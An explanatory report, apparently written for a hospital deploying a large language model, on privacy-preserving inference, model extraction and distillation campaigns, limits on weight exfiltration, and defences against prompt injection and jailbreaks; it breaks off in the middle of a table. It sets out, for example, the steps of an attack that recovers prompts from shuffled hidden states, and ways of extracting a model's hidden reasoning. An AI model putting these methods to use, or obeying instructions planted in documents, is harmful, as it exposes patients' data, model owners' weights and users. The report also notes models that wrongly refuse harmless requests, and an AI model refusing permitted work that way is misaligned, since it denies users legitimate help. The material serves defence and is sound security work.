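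The attacker in this test tried different page orders, which was bound to fail because a 64 MB model has 32 pages and about 10^35 possible orders. But each page still contains 2 MB of unencrypted weights. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, a thief could probably work out where each page belongs by comparing it with the public model. Treating CloakLM as equivalent to encryption would be premature until someone has tested it against attacks designed to defeat it.

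CloakLM also relies on the host's operating system and administrators being trustworthy, because they could read the map. It rearranges only weights, so it does not protect prompts in the KV cache. That makes it a poor fit for the hospital, which runs a public model and worries mainly about patient data. It is more useful to a company that runs its own secret model on rented accelerators, controls its own serving software, and fears someone else in the data centre.

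## Computing on encrypted or disguised data

A TEE keeps a prompt secret only while the chip's protections hold, and someone with access to the machine can break them. Cryptographic methods don't depend on those protections, because the server never receives the prompt in readable form. If they were fast enough, they would suit a hospital that rents its model from a company it doesn't trust.

### Adding encrypted numbers

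Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the client can read. A toy version needs only ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the hospital's secret key is 997. To encrypt a number, the hospital adds a random multiple of the key:

- A dose of 12 mg becomes 12 + 35 × 997 = 34,907.
- A dose of 30 mg becomes 30 + 58 × 997 = 57,856.

The server adds the encrypted numbers and returns 92,763. The hospital divides this by 997 and keeps the remainder, 42, which is the total dose.

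Multiplying the two encrypted numbers also works, and leaves a remainder of 360. But multiplying again by an encrypted 3 gives 1,080, which is more than the key, so the remainder is a meaningless 83. The toy scheme therefore allows only a few multiplications in a row. Real schemes have a similar limit for a different reason. They add a small random error to each encrypted number to stop anyone with a few known examples from working out the key, and these errors grow as the server calculates.

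Most research on running language models on encrypted data uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block. Each block allows a fixed number of multiplications in a row, called levels. When they run out, the server must refresh the block, an operation called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, describe a system with 13 usable levels. One bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

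### Why non-linear steps cost so much

Multiplying by a weight matrix uses few levels, but the steps between these multiplications use more. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials and division, and normalisation needs a square root. CKKS can only add, multiply and move numbers around within a block, so engineers approximate each of these functions with a polynomial. Kanpak and Unat's polynomial for GELU, another common function, includes the 47th power of its input, which takes at least six multiplications in a row, almost half the available levels.

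The server must also choose each new token without learning which one it chose, so it has to process the whole vocabulary every time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the approximations can make it choose the wrong one.

Kanpak and Unat tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. At first, each token needed 11,751 bootstraps and took 4,715 seconds. They then skipped unnecessary bootstraps, packed more values into each block and added an encrypted KV cache. These changes reduced each token to 1,072 bootstraps and 544 seconds. Bootstrapping still took nearly three quarters of that time. Processing the prompt took another 77 minutes.

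Homomorphic encryption could hide the hospital's prompts from a company that hosts the model. But the server in this design holds the weights unencrypted, so the encryption wouldn't stop the hospital from copying a vendor's model installed on its premises.

### Splitting secrets between servers

Secure multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares held by different parties. Suppose the hospital and its two servers keep only the remainder after dividing each sum by 100. The hospital splits the 12 mg dose into 47 and 65, which add up to 112 and leave 12, and the 30 mg dose into 91 and 39. Server A adds 47 and 91 and gets 38. Server B adds 65 and 39 and gets 4. The hospital adds these results and again gets 42.

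Neither server can learn a dose from its own shares, but together they could read everything. Their operators must therefore not collude, so renting both servers from the same cloud company would defeat the purpose. Alternatively, the client can be one of the parties. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes two-party methods in which the provider doesn't see the prompt and the client learns nothing about the weights.

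Multiplying two secret numbers is harder than adding them, because some of the work combines a share from server A with one from server B, which requires the servers to exchange disguised messages. A non-linear step can take many exchanges, each starting only after the previous one finishes. If a model with 80 layers needed 50 exchanges per layer, each token would need 4,000 exchanges. *FuseFSS* (2026) assumes a delay of 0.5 milliseconds on a local network and 4 milliseconds over a longer distance. With those delays, each token would take 2 seconds on the local network or 16 seconds over the longer distance, not counting the time to send the data.

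Network traffic usually causes most of the delay for large models, but a faster connection wouldn't remove the rest. When *Federated Inference* (2026) tested a small model without network communication, processing took less than a second with two parties and several seconds with five.

Some designs reduce the computing overhead by having the client do the non-linear steps. *CipherGenome* (2026) does this for a model that analyses DNA, and processes 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two H100s. But it sends about 9 MB over the network for each token. At that rate, a patient record of 4,096 tokens would need 37 GB of traffic, which would take about half a minute on a 10-gigabit connection. The hospital would also still need its own accelerator.

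### Minutes for each token

Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, report a much faster system than Kanpak and Unat's for generating text under homomorphic encryption. The multi-party figure below comes from PUMA, a 2023 system and the first to run a 7-billion-parameter model using multi-party computation. It is included to show the trend, since most multi-party tests still use much smaller models.

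| Method | Model | Hardware | Time per generated token | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (Kanpak and Unat) | GPT-2 small, 0.12 billion parameters | One H100 | 544 seconds | Measured |
| Homomorphic encryption (Kanpak and Unat) | Llama-3-8B, 8 billion | One H100 | At least 1,569 seconds | Calculated from the number of bootstraps |
| Homomorphic encryption (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, 8 billion | One A100 | Under 100 seconds | Estimated from timings of separate parts |
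| Multi-party computation (PUMA, in *From Models to Services*) | 7 billion | Three parties | About 300 seconds | Measured |

The two estimates for Llama-3-8B differ mainly because of the software. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a bootstrap time of 19 milliseconds on an H100, though with different settings. At that speed, Kanpak and Unat's 4,260 bootstraps per token would take about 80 seconds, close to Yu and colleagues' figure.

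The methods are rapidly getting faster. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues processed a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for a 2025 method. Two months later, You and colleagues reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

Running the hospital's model on encrypted data is still far from practical. Kanpak and Unat calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs 15,668 bootstraps per token. Generating a 500-token discharge summary would take 33 days at their bootstrapping speed, or 41 hours at 19 milliseconds per bootstrap. These figures assume a context of only 33 tokens, and a full patient record would take longer.

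### Shuffling and the attack that undid it

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to disguise the values and let an ordinary accelerator compute with them. At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its hidden state. Several schemes shuffle these numbers into a secret random order before revealing them to the server. Some steps treat each number separately, so the order doesn't matter, and for others the weights can be shuffled to match.

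Shuffling values is much faster than encrypting them. *PermLLM* (2024) claims private inference within three seconds. It argues that guessing the order is infeasible because even the attention scores have more than 2^117 possible arrangements. *CENTAUR* (2024) reports that attacks on its shuffled values produced only garbled text.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to guess the order. They explain the attack on shuffled values in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025):

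1. The attacker runs the model on possible first tokens and records the hidden state each one produces.
2. They sort the numbers in each recorded state, and those in the shuffled state from the victim's prompt, by size. Shuffling doesn't change the numbers themselves, so 3, 8, 5 and 8, 5, 3 both become 3, 5, 8.
3. They keep the token with the closest match, then repeat the process for the next one. If the scheme has also shuffled the tokens' positions, they compare each guess with all the remaining states.

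The search is manageable because the attacker finds one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt needs at most 6.4 million guesses. An attacker who tries likely tokens first needs only about 100 guesses per token, and the attack typically takes around two minutes.

The researchers tested 1,000 prompts on each of two models, with both the numbers and the token positions shuffled. Depending on the model and layer, they recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of the prompts perfectly. The attack generally requires the model's weights, which any administrator of the hospital's server can read.

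Adding a little noise to the shuffled values largely stopped this version of the attack without making the model noticeably worse. But Thomas and colleagues warned that a better attack might still succeed, and *Hidden No More* reports successful attacks on various noise-based defences. Thomas and colleagues' alternative, Cascade, divides the prompt's tokens among several parties. It resisted the attacks they tried, but earlier schemes relied on the same kind of evidence.

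Shuffling also fails to hide a model from its users. In some designs, the server sends the client shuffled results with a little noise added. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) shows that noise small enough to keep the answers correct is also small enough for the client to remove by rounding. The client can then recover a layer's weights, though not their original order, by choosing suitable inputs.

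Hidden states without any disguise are even easier to read. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) attacked models split between different people's machines, and two of their three attacks reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends that a model's last hidden states be considered as sensitive as the original text. If the hospital saves any hidden states for debugging, it should protect them like patient records.

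### Noise that the TEE can subtract

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) combines a TEE on the main processor with an ordinary accelerator. The TEE adds noise to values before sending them to the accelerator, then removes the noise's effect from the results. For example, to multiply a hidden value of 12 by a weight of 3, the TEE might add noise of 50 and send 62. The accelerator returns 186. The TEE has already calculated the noise's effect, 150, and subtracts it to get 36.

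This works only for linear steps, so the TEE computes the other steps itself. SpliTEE sets the amount of noise using differential privacy. More noise hides the values better but causes larger rounding errors when the TEE removes it. At an epsilon of 1, 84 of 100 answers were identical to the ordinary model's, and the rest were very close in meaning. At an epsilon of 10, all 100 were identical. Slalom, an earlier design that first rounds values to whole numbers, produced no identical answers in the same test.

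SpliTEE was about twice as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. With Qwen3-4B, an 800-token answer took up to 36 seconds instead of 83. But with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SpliTEE was still 8.4 times slower on average than an unprotected accelerator. An accelerator with its own confidential mode usually loses less than 10% of its speed with suitable software, so SpliTEE makes sense only where that mode is unavailable.

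These times also leave out the preparation. The TEE must calculate the effect of the noise itself, since the accelerator would have to see the noise to do it. The TEE therefore does the same matrix multiplications as before, but in advance, and it can use each result only once. For a typical 70-billion-parameter model, the stored noise and corrections would take about 32 MB per token at four bytes per number. A 4,096-token patient record would use up about 130 GB of this stored data.

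The privacy guarantee is weaker than it appears because its epsilon of 1 covers only one token in one masked operation. It also uses a different definition of privacy from the one used for private training. For a 100-token prompt, epsilon rises to 10, and combining the operations in one pass through the Llama model raises it to about 92. Each generated token increases it further. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for the whole run would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

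The practical evidence for SpliTEE's security is a test attack that trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the values sent to the accelerator. The reconstructions were about 80% similar in meaning to the originals without noise and about 5% similar with it. With noise, they also shared fewer words with the originals than unrelated prompts share with one another. However, the attack used values from only one layer at a time, and combining layers might reveal more.

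SpliTEE also assumes that the operator runs the software correctly and only tries to read what passes through the accelerator. It does not cover side channels in the TEE. Its prototype uses Intel TDX, and TDXRay recovered prompts from TDX by tracking memory lookups.

### Choosing a method

Homomorphic encryption is more practical when the hospital needs a label instead of generated text. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million parameters that is often used for classification, in 15 seconds on one H100 and about 5 seconds on eight. At that speed, an outside company could sort encrypted referral letters by urgency.

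| Method | Reasonable model size | Delay to accept | Suitable threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | About 100 million parameters, for classification | Seconds to minutes per document | An operator who must not see the data, even with full control of the hardware |
| Multi-party computation | About 100 million, or up to 7 billion for rare, short answers | Up to minutes per token | Parties that keep secrets from each other and will not collude |
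| TEE with removable noise | 3 to 4 billion, the sizes tested | Tens of seconds per long answer | An operator who may read accelerator memory but cannot break the TEE |
| Shuffling alone | None | Not applicable | None, if the attacker may have the weights |

For its 70-billion-parameter model, the hospital should use its own server or, if it rents, accelerators with a confidential mode.

None of these methods suits the nightly fine-tuning. Even if all 50,000 notes were only 128 tokens long, the system built by You and colleagues would need about 15 days on eight H100s to run them once through an 8-billion-parameter model. That is only the forward pass, and training also needs a backward pass and adapter updates.

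Removable noise looks impractical for training the hospital's model, even though LoRA makes it more promising by leaving the large weight matrices unchanged. At 500 tokens per note, one forward pass would use about 800 TB of prepared noise and corrections, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested only serving. The hospital should therefore train on hardware it controls, or inside a TEE at a roughly 30% loss of speed.

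## Stopping the model from being copied or carried off

Encrypting a model's files makes them useless to a thief who takes nothing else, but someone can still copy the model through its answers, and an intruder or employee can still take the weights once the server has decrypted them. These thefts matter most to a vendor or developer with a secret model. The hospital's main model is public, so only the hospital's adapters are at risk.

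### Calculating weights from probabilities

Wang and Luan use the term model extraction for replicating a private model by sending it a limited number of requests. A successful copy can also help an attacker recover the original's training data, so copying an adapter could help expose the patient notes it was trained on.

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could calculate some of a commercial model's actual weights. A model's last step multiplies its hidden state, *h*, by a weight matrix, *W*, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

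z = Wh

In a model like the hospital's, *W* has about 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns. Each list of scores therefore has about 128,000 entries, but every list is a combination of the same 8,192 columns. Once an attacker has collected 8,192 sufficiently different lists, any further list is a combination of those they already have. The attacker can work out the length of the hidden state from the number of lists this takes, and can recover *W* from the lists themselves, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

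Commercial services reported probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but some also let customers raise the score of any token. An attacker could raise an unlikely token's score by a known amount, read its probability, and subtract the increase. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The simplest fix is to stop customers' adjustments from affecting the reported probabilities.

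The attack recovers only the last layer, about 1 billion of the hospital model's 70 billion weights. If each request revealed four new scores, the attack would need about 262 million requests. The hospital's server returns only text, which blocks this method as long as users also can't adjust token scores.

### Training another model on the answers

In distillation, someone sends a model many prompts, collects its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Because the method requires only text, a competitor can also distill someone else's model without access to its weights.

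In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is especially useful for training. Others asked Claude to grade answers so that the scores could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by MiniMax, one of the three laboratories, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

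Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes later and larger campaigns:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
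| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

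The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a copied model improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not measure them precisely. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

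Some campaigns also exposed other people's data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The forwarded requests included working passwords and internal company code.

### Whether distillation is theft

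On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. At least one passage has its dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not released until later in 2025.

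China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide and that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models themselves, as Xinhua reports in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer requests for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

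The ministry's charge of double standards has some merit. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic says this was fair use. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids competitors from training on Claude's answers.

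The evidence is also disputed. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new Kimi K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This suggests distillation, but K3 could have learned to do so from Claude's answers on public web pages. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers found the evidence lacking. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus, another Claude model, but not Fable.

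Whether training on another model's answers is theft remains a legal and political question. Using stolen credit cards and access keys, or secretly forwarding customers' data, is wrong either way. Anthropic holds most of the evidence for its accusations and has a commercial interest in them. Still, it describes the methods in detail and gives account counts, and the accused companies have offered little specific rebuttal.

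### Making a copy harder to train

Hiding token probabilities does nothing against distillation, because the copier needs only the answers. It helps more to hide the model's reasoning, as Claude now does by giving a summary with an encrypted reference to the full version for use later in the conversation. But Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains such reasoning. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the few techniques that worked.

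Limiting how many requests each account can send makes copying slower and more expensive. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a limit of 50 a day, it would have needed about 60,000 accounts to send that many. Identity checks make accounts harder to create, but copiers can use stolen identities or pay a reseller for accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

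Providers look for accounts that act together, for example by sharing payment methods, synchronising their requests or sending thousands of variations on one prompt. Resellers make this harder by mixing copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Some also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The requests in the sold conversations came from real users doing their own work, so there may be no suspicious pattern to find.

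The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers so that those answers are less useful for training. This would be dangerous on the hospital's server, because if the detector wrongly flagged a busy doctor, the doctor could receive a slightly wrong summary with no warning.

A watermark may provide evidence after a model has been copied. For each token, the serving software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and slightly favours one half. In 500 tokens of ordinary text, about 250 would come from the favoured half. If a watermarked answer had 300, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 1 in 200,000. A model trained on enough watermarked answers can pick up the same preference, so the original model's owner can test a suspected copy by collecting many of its answers.

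But Wang and Luan note that paraphrasing, substituting words, or translating a text into another language and back can weaken a watermark. If rewriting replaced half the tokens in the example, the expected count would fall to 275, a count that occurs by chance in about one in 70 texts. A watermark also can't show how the other developer got the text, which could have come from a website where a customer had published it.

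Contract terms let a provider close accounts and sue, although suing is difficult when the customer used a false name or is in another country. They are more useful when the vendor knows the customer. If the hospital licensed a closed model, its 300 users could collect 150,000 answers, the scale of DeepSeek's first reported campaign, in ten days by making 50 requests each per day. Limits on individual users wouldn't prevent this, so the vendor would want a contract that forbids training competing models on the answers. The hospital should insist on an exception for its own adapters, because its nightly job trains them on discharge summaries that the model drafted and doctors corrected. A blanket ban would make this routine fine-tuning a breach of contract.

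### Five levels of protection for the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets an exact copy of the model without training anything. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
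| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access only as needed |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Outbound limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
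| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. The experts largely agreed on the measures for the lowest two levels but disagreed about the highest two. Some argued that SL3 measures were enough against everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

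RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching it by 2028 or 2029, starting with buildings, hardware and staffing that take years to plan. Developers have not published estimates of their current levels, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a personal one. The speaker also says that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops. A developer that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

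A thief may be able to steal a model without breaking into the machine that serves it. Jain and colleagues describe attacks from a neighbouring machine that can reach the accelerator's memory, from another tenant's accelerator on the same high-speed network, and from a device that taps the connection between processor and accelerator. They cite earlier work in which an attacker rebuilt a model exactly just by observing that connection. Each route bypasses the serving software, and the stolen data may leave through equipment that the model owner doesn't monitor.

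### What an outbound limit buys

Weights are enormous compared with the text a model produces, so a server can send answers at full speed while releasing weights only very slowly. Over an unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit a second, the hospital's 140 GB model could leave in about 19 minutes. A channel limited to 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, carries only 4,000 bytes a second:

140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = 35,000,000 seconds, or about 405 days

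That is enough for 40 answers at once, each at 25 tokens a second. A thief who wanted to avoid disrupting those answers could use only the spare capacity. If a tenth of the channel were free, the theft would take about 11 years.

These figures are for a thief who takes the full-sized file through one channel. Storing each parameter in half a byte, as many people who run models already do, would shrink this one to 35 GB with some loss of quality.

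| What the thief does | Time |
|---|---|
| Sends 140 GB over an open 1-gigabit connection | 19 minutes |
| Sends 140 GB through one limited channel | 405 days |
| Shrinks the model to 35 GB first | 101 days |
| Sends the 35 GB through ten limited channels | 10 days |
| Copies 140 GB to a portable disk at 1 GB a second | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Sends an 84 MB adapter through one limited channel | Under 6 hours |

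The limit must therefore apply to total outgoing traffic, including logs, backups and administrators' connections. A separate network device should enforce it, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a limit set in software. Staff also have to watch for steady unexplained traffic, since a delay of 405 days only helps if someone notices the copying in that time.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. The hospital pads its answers for privacy, and sending 40 of them at once, each at 256 bytes every half second, takes about 20,000 bytes a second. Raising the limit to allow this would cut the time to steal the full model from 405 days to 79. A nightly backup to another building would need a far higher limit, or a separate connection with its own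 controls.

The last row of the table matters most for the hospital, because someone could copy an adapter out in one night. At 500 tokens each, the 50,000 patient notes would take only about seven hours to send out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) similarly notes that some of the know-how behind a model can leak in a brief conversation. For secrets this small, the hospital's access rules and its list of approved outside addresses matter more than a speed limit.

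Network limits cannot stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the hospital should also disable unused ports, search for unauthorised devices, and record every disk that enters or leaves the server room. Neither these precautions nor the outbound limit would protect a vendor's secret model from the hospital itself.

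## Training and filtering against instruction attacks

An attacker who can't access the weights may still be able to control the model with text, such as an instruction hidden in a referral letter. Neither encryption nor a TEE prevents this.

### One stream of tokens

When the ward doctor pastes in a letter and asks for a summary, the serving software combines the hospital's standing rules (the system prompt), the doctor's request and the letter into a single list of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but they are only more tokens in the list. Every token the model produces depends on everything before it, and no step in the calculation stops a sentence in the letter from acting as a command.

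Database programmers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for a name and careless software runs it. The usual cure is to send commands and values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. Jiang, Yang and colleagues, in *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models*, compare SQL injection with instruction attacks and point out that a language model receives both instructions and data as text. It has no separate channel for the data.

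The hospital can't tell the model to ignore every instruction in a document. Referral letters contain many legitimate ones, such as a request to repeat a blood test in two weeks, and the summary has to include them for the doctor. The model has to use the meaning of each sentence to distinguish information for the doctor from attempts to redirect the model, and a skilled attacker makes the two look alike.

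### Kinds of instruction attack

In a direct prompt injection, the user types text that replaces the task the operator set. In an indirect one, the text is in something the model reads for the user, who may be the victim. Jiang and colleagues describe attackers leaving the text on a web page for a model to find, emailing it, tricking a user into pasting it, or hiding it in an image. In prompt theft, the attacker gets the model to reveal its system prompt. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its safety rules.

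Jiang and colleagues also describe two explanations for why jailbreaks work. First, developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of text than general training, so a harmful request in an unusual form may get through.

Chinese safety tests have used "instruction attack" for a somewhat different set of attacks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University defined six kinds in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) and collected 2,794 prompts for them. They paid the writers double for prompts that produced an unsafe answer.

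| Category in the 2023 test | Prompts | Closest term today |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | 561 | Direct prompt injection |
| Prompt leaking | 162 | Prompt theft |
| Role play | 498 | Jailbreak |
| Unsafe topic | 504 | Undisguised harmful request |
| Question containing an unsafe opinion | 540 | Loaded question, sometimes an innocent one |
| Reverse exposure, such as asking which gambling sites to avoid | 529 | Jailbreak |

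Sun and colleagues concluded that all 15 models were less safe under instruction attacks than in ordinary conversation. But in a snapshot of their public leaderboard, six of the 12 models were safer under instruction attacks, and all six had overall scores below 60 out of 100. Perhaps models that follow instructions poorly are also less likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

The user types every prompt in this test, so it doesn't cover indirect injection. If an appliance vendor quotes a high score for "instruction attacks", the hospital should ask whether the test included hostile documents and how old it is. Liu, Cui and colleagues judged in *JailBench* (2025) that existing Chinese benchmarks generally failed to expose models' weaknesses.

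### Training the model to rank its instructions

Many developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The operator's rules come first, then the user's requests, and text from documents or tools has no authority of its own. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to favour the answer that follows the higher-ranked source.

Training a model to rank instructions makes it less likely to obey a hidden one but can't rule it out. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites an attacking model, trained by trial and error, that got injections past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 despite their built-in hierarchies. Too strict a ranking can also make a model less useful. If a doctor pastes in a treatment protocol and asks the model to follow it, the model may only describe the protocol.

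StruQ, a defence from 2024, makes the boundary between request and document clearer:

1. The software reserves special markers for an instruction field and a data field, and deletes any copies of those markers from the letter, so that its author can't fake a boundary.
2. It puts the doctor's request in the instruction field and the letter in the data field.
3. Before deployment, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples with instructions planted in the data field. The correct answers ignore them.

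SecAlign, a successor, pairs each training example with two answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign extends this to models that use tools.

Google also trained Gemini on attacks. According to SecurityWeek, one attack that repeatedly revised its text in an email test succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

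Training against misuse can also make a model refuse legitimate work. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but wrongly refused harmless ones more often. At the hospital, a model with the same problem might refuse to summarise an overdose case.

### Marking the untrusted text

An operator can add some protection without training the model. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's. Gemini includes a similar measure, which Google calls security thought reinforcement, along with filters and requests for the user's confirmation.

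These methods need very little extra computation, since repeating a 50-token request after a 4,096-token record makes the prompt about 1% longer. But they depend on the model following the added text, and an attacker can write a letter that takes the markers or the repeated request into account.

### Filters and false alarms

A filter, or classifier, is a separate model that labels text as safe or suspicious. An input filter checks the prompt and any documents before the main model reads them, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Many input filters are small models that add little delay.

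A filter can look accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. The filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests:

- **Real attacks flagged:** 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- **Ordinary requests flagged:** 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If staff spent two minutes on each, they would need almost 34 hours a day. For half the alarms to be real, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary request in 10,500. The hospital is smaller, but if its 300 users each sent 50 requests a day, the same filter would raise about 150 false alarms daily.

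A slower, more careful filter could check only the flagged requests. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would flag about nine real attacks and ten harmless requests. In practice the two would share some mistakes, since both are likely to misclassify an oddly worded letter.

The response to an alarm also matters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" set off the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The system switched to a less capable model, and later answered the same question normally. The hospital could likewise let a doctor read the summary of a flagged letter, with a warning, while blocking any action the model tries to take because of the letter.

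Other detectors test how a document affects a model. DataSentinel gives a model an instruction to repeat a secret word and ignore the document that follows. If the word is missing from the output, the document has probably changed the model's task. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the document probably caused it. The second run roughly doubles the computation.

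### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test defences with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

In each round of the automated attacks, a program proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the best texts to write the next batch. In some experiments, a language model altered the most successful texts. In others, the attacking model's weights were updated based on the results. The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to write attacks by hand.

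| Defence | What it does | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
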